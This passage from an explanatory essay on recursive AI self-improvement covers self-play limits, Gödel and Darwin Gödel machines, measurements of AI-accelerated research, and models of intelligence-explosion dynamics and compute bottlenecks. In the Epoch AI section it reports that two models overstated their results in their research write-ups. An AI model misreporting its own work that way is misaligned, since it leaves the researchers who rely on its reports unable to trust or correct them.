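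Absolute Zero checks answers exactly by running code, which prevents rewards for wrong answers but not for pointless questions, much as Lean accepts trivial theorems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that Absolute Zero tended to set trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined.

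Liu and colleagues propose that self-play keeps working only while each round produces more learnable information than the last. They measure this by epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Tasks that are too easy contain little of it, and tasks that are too hard look like noise. They argue that three things are needed to keep the amount rising:

- Setting and marking tasks has to stay easier than solving them, and improvements in the solver have to feed back into both.
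- The model's size or thinking time has to grow, so that it can absorb more complicated structure.
- The system has to look for new information from outside.

Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from small experiments with the same kinds of programming task. Stronger models wrote tasks with more learnable information. Tasks that involved inferring a program from examples contained more of it than tasks that involved predicting an output or finding an input. As solvers got larger, the measured amount first rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. Over several rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated without growing steadily, while the solver got worse and the tasks fell into a few patterns.

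This supports their diagnosis more than their remedy, because they did not build a system that meets all three conditions and show that it keeps improving. They also acknowledge that learnable information may be useless for a given task, and that epiplexity is a new measure that few people have tested. Outside information is most clearly needed for questions about the world. But programming languages allow an unlimited supply of different tasks, so if a closed system runs out of interesting ones, it is because it failed to look for them.

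### Hidden rules and borrowed bits

Neither better tasks nor an exact check can supply information that is missing from the machine. Zenil and colleagues demonstrate this with small programs that each print a sequence of 0s and 1s. They collected 11,250 programs, chose 48 as targets and showed a learner the first eight bits that each target printed. There are only 256 possible eight-bit sequences, so many programs could fit the same start.

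The learner then went through 14 rounds under each of three conditions. In the closed condition, it picked a program that fitted its evidence, used it to predict the next bit and added that prediction to the evidence. It ended up predicting 53.8% of the later bits correctly, barely better than chance, and found the right program for only one target in 48. In the second condition, it received the true value of a randomly chosen bit each round, and its accuracy reached 99.0%. In the third, it received the true value of a bit it selected, the one for which its leading candidate programs' predictions differed most. Its accuracy reached 100%, and it found the right program for every target, taking about five rounds on average compared with seven for random bits.

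In all three versions the learner's chosen program agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted. In the closed version this agreement didn't show that the program was right, because the program had generated most of the evidence itself. Zenil and colleagues call the source of the true bits an external verifier, but that source supplied facts about a hidden sequence, so the learner was in effect making observations. The experiment shows that self-judgement can't replace observation, but leaves open whether it could replace an exact check. The experiment also didn't involve a language model, and the closed learner had little information to use because the eight starting bits left so much undecided.

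In another of their experiments, the learner saw only 16 bits but could search through longer and longer programs for ones that fitted them. In the largest search, averaging the predictions of all the programs that fitted gave an accuracy of 75%, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same bits. The search succeeded because the learner had a suitable prior, a list of candidate programs that included the right one. More computation on the same bits therefore improved the learner's predictions a great deal, although treating its own guesses as new bits did not help at all.

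## Does AI that improves AI need experiments?

Most of the systems described so far got better at their tasks using learning procedures that people wrote. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion concerns a machine that also improves its learning procedure. Such a machine needs a way to tell whether a change to itself is an improvement. It can try to prove beforehand that the change will help, or make the change and test the result.

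### Proof before change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical machine that changes itself only after a proof. It starts with one program that deals with its tasks and another that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, its goal and whatever its designers know about its environment. The goal is to make some utility as large as possible, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

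utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the present code

As soon as the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better change the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, given the axioms and the way the machine searches.

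The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. Suppose it has a year left to run, and it can prove that a new version of one subroutine gives the same results in half the time. If installing the new version takes a minute, the change is worthwhile whatever tasks come up. This is the same kind of gain as sorting a list by selection sort instead of testing every possible ordering, and it needs no observation.

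Few improvements are so easy to prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may have to ignore some changes that would help. The logician Henry Rice proved that no general method can answer every question about what an arbitrary program computes. Schmidhuber replies that such results are less of an obstacle in practice, because a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events. He adds that if a change has no proof, people can't do much either. But people improve software every day without proofs, by running it and seeing whether it works better.

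The greater difficulty is that nobody has the axioms needed to prove that a change will improve an AI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a language model that writes code. An extra tool for running tests would probably help it, but that depends on how the model was trained and what people ask it to do, and a tool designed for one setup may make it perform worse in another. A proof that the tool helps would need premises about billions of weights and about future requests.

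The Gödel machine also relies on observation. It receives inputs for as long as it runs, and Schmidhuber expects it might prove that an experiment is worth doing. In the Two Coins Game, it could prove that watching a few tosses before betting is worth the delay, but it couldn't learn from the proof how the coins will land.

### Change first, then test

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent's own code is a set of files, so the agent can edit itself.

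Each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent can be picked. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. Each copy first attempts ten programming tasks, and the copies that do better are tested on more. A copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

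After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real software projects, while the original solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing the best attempt.

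Some of the measured gain was luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to choose between agents, over seven points more than it scored on the full collection. With only 50 tasks, chance alone commonly moves a score by six or seven points, and the agent with the highest score tends to be one that got lucky. The rest of the gain was real, and some of it carried over to other conditions. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, and its design raised a newer language model's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%.

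The experiments also showed some sign of recursion. In one comparison, the original agent kept writing all the changes even as its descendants improved, and progress soon tapered off. In another, the system kept only its latest working version, and one bad change made the next improvement harder. Two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a system that accepted only immediate gains would have missed that agent.

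A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with two rounds running at once, so each new agent took roughly eight hours to write and test. The language model and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues expect the model's abilities to limit what the system can do. Other designs loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how promising a whole line of descent is instead of by one agent's score.

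In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise between proof and trial. Their system accepts a change only if a statistical test supports it, and it limits the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. If the limit is 5%, for example, the system could allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second and so on, since these risks never add up to more than 5%. But later changes then need stronger evidence, so the system may reject some that would have helped.

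The Darwin Gödel Machine needed experiments, but they did not require observing the outside world. It ran in a sandbox on a computer, where it could check exactly whether a program passed a test. However, people supplied the tasks and took many of them from bugs in software that other people used.

### What a training run measures

Experiments in AI laboratories are usually larger. To test a new training method, researchers might train one small model with it and another without it, then compare how well the two predict stored text that neither was trained on. The result follows from the code, the starting weights, the random numbers and the stored text, so it is in the deductive closure of what the machine already holds. Researchers run the experiment because nobody knows a quicker way to work out the answer, just as nobody knows a quick way to find the millionth row of rule 30.

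A training run is therefore a long calculation, and an isolated machine with enough chips could do it. But the calculation measures how well a model fits data from the world. If the text describes how people argue, cook and fall ill, a model that predicts it well has learned something about those things from observations people recorded when they wrote it. Checking predictions against the text is exact, and it can show which of two methods learns more from the text, but not whether the text is true or still current. Held-back text also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, and an isolated machine can't get new text from the world.

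Other experiments need new feedback from the environment. A company that wants to know whether people prefer a model's new way of answering has to let people use it. A program's speed on a particular chip is a physical fact, but a machine can measure it without outside contact. Developing a better way to make chips takes laboratories and factories. AI research does need experiments, but much of the waiting is for computation to finish rather than for feedback from the world.

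### What agents can do in AI research

In two tests from 2026, AI agents got an open research question and money for experiments. The research group Epoch AI reported the first in October, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. If the human method had saved 100 hours of training, the models' methods would have saved 15 and 2 hours. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method. They already knew of it, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

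Kirgis and colleagues ran the other test in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most earlier tests used narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, unlike much AI research. Two papers are a very small sample. Still, the agents in both tests could run experiments and fell short anyway, so a lack of experiments was not their only difficulty. They also had to decide what to try and how to interpret the results.

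The laboratories' own figures show faster progress on more clearly defined work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

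Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that part of the rise may reflect a change in the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. It also reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a method began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

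METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to try to measure the effect on overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

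Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR gives a wider range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, and warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real progress. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were correct for individuals, it would not mean that the whole company moved that fast.

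METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. The amount of computing the experiments used is also not public. The report is good evidence that AI can speed up a laboratory that runs many experiments, but it doesn't show how fast the laboratory could progress with fewer.

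### The software feedback loop

Suppose that AI could do all the work of human AI researchers. Better software would let the same chips run more of these artificial researchers, who could then improve the software again. The research organisation Forethought has studied this loop in detail. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model of it by Tom Davidson and colleagues. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing, so that the total research labour is C × A. The rate at which A improves is

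dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Combining the powers of A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes only 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must break down before then. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8, and the loop still helps, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

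The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns are normal. For example, he notes that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled regularly for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas for improving AI become harder to find in the same way, a machine twice as good at research may not improve itself twice as fast.

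This is a strong objection to the assumption that improvements will keep coming at the same pace for the same effort, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the model already includes diminishing returns. Chips kept improving for decades because the number of researchers grew, and in the software loop each improvement supplies more researchers. The loop speeds up if the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad gives good reason to expect a substantial β, but the objection needs β to be greater than λ, and we can't tell from the history of chips whether that is true of AI software.

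The formula as Ord gives it also has an important omission. It includes computing, C, only for running the artificial researchers, but in practice they would also need chips for their experiments.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If a researcher spends half their time writing code and the other half waiting for results, instant coding would only double their output. Similarly, *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, puts the speed-up of engineering at 1.6 times but that of overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on other kinds of work and on computing power for experiments. METR's later, higher figure suggests that such limits had not yet stopped the acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

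There is some evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. If coding had taken half their time and nothing could replace the other half, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. However, some of the extra code may be worth little. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, concludes that agents have probably more than doubled what individual researchers get done, although others at METR disagree.

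Economists describe such limits by how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and C the computing available for experiments. If both matter equally at the start, a common formula for research output is

output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how well labour can replace computing. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing stays fixed.

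| Research labour | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

Adding researchers could at most double the output if the elasticity is ½, but could increase it without limit if the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using a basic model, they found that labour and computing can replace each other fairly well. In a second model, they assumed that as the leading AI systems grow, experiments must grow too to be informative about them. With this model, they found from the same data that the two are complements, so a shortage of computing would hold research back. Four companies over a decade provide little data, and none had anything like a fully automated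 research staff.

The two results reflect a disagreement about what experiments are for. If small models usually show which methods will work in large ones, clever researchers can do a great deal with few chips. They can choose better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and find mistakes before a run begins. More efficient training would also help, because halving the compute each experiment needs lets the same chips run twice as many. If some effects appear only at full size, these savings help less, because the relevant experiments need more compute with each generation of larger models.

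OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. Their median answer was 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These were hypothetical choices by people who still had most of their chips, so they can't show what a hundred times as much labour would be worth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that computing could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the use of agents and the supply of computing had both grown, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

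METR (2026) has proposed a measure that adds the cost of labour to the cost of experiments. It compares how much agents and people achieve for what they spend, using problems whose solutions people have already worked hard to improve. The first results come from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls them underwhelming, but notes that newer models could change that.

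### The time each cycle takes

The software model treats improvement as continuous, like water filling a bath. Real improvements arrive in steps, because somebody has to design a new system, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of the nth step its generation time, T_n, and the gain in capability from it ΔA_n. Growth is "singular" if capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

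- The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

If every step takes a year, growth can't be singular, however large the gains are. A system whose capability starts at 2 and is squared every year reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the capability is still finite after any number of years. If the steps take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a gain of 1 per step makes growth singular.

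The total time for an endless series of steps stays finite only if the time per step approaches zero quickly enough. If the steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first hundred take a little over five years, the first thousand take about seven and a half, and the total eventually passes any number of years.

Waiting for experiments matters most when AI improves AI. Suppose that designing the first new system takes six months, and each later design takes half as long as the one before. The designing would take less than a year in total, however many steps there were. But if every new system also needs a two-month experiment, ten steps take about 32 months, and each further step adds at least two more no matter how clever the designers become, so there is no singularity.

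Progress could still be extremely fast. If capability doubled at every step and each step took just over two months, capability would grow almost 64-fold each year. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential when the steps can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. A minimum time for experiments rules out growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still allows a dramatic speed-up. In an interview by Wiblin (2026), however, Ord says he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

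How short each step could get depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds for a change to the software around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a successor to today's chip-making technology. The shortest steps improve only a small part of the system, and would soon run out of improvements to make if the rest stayed the same. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changed only the software around its model, needed about eight hours per agent.

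Calculations can be sped up in ways that many observations can't. Faster chips and more efficient training shorten a training run, although adding chips can't reduce the time to zero because the updates have to happen in order. But if a machine has to find out whether a new teaching method helps pupils over a school year, each trial takes a year however fast the machine is. It could test many methods on different classes at once, but any year-long trial designed from the results would take another year.

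METR's estimate of a doubled pace fits both singular growth in AI research and a gradual change from one steady growth rate to a higher one, since the growth rate rises in both. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't distinguish the two without further assumptions. Ord therefore suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

The quantity A that grows in the software model is efficiency. Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make today's kind of system good at everything, because training works best where a program can score the answers. A machine that could retrain itself in a second might master every problem whose answer can be checked exactly, but still be unable to write funnier jokes than its stored transcripts allow.
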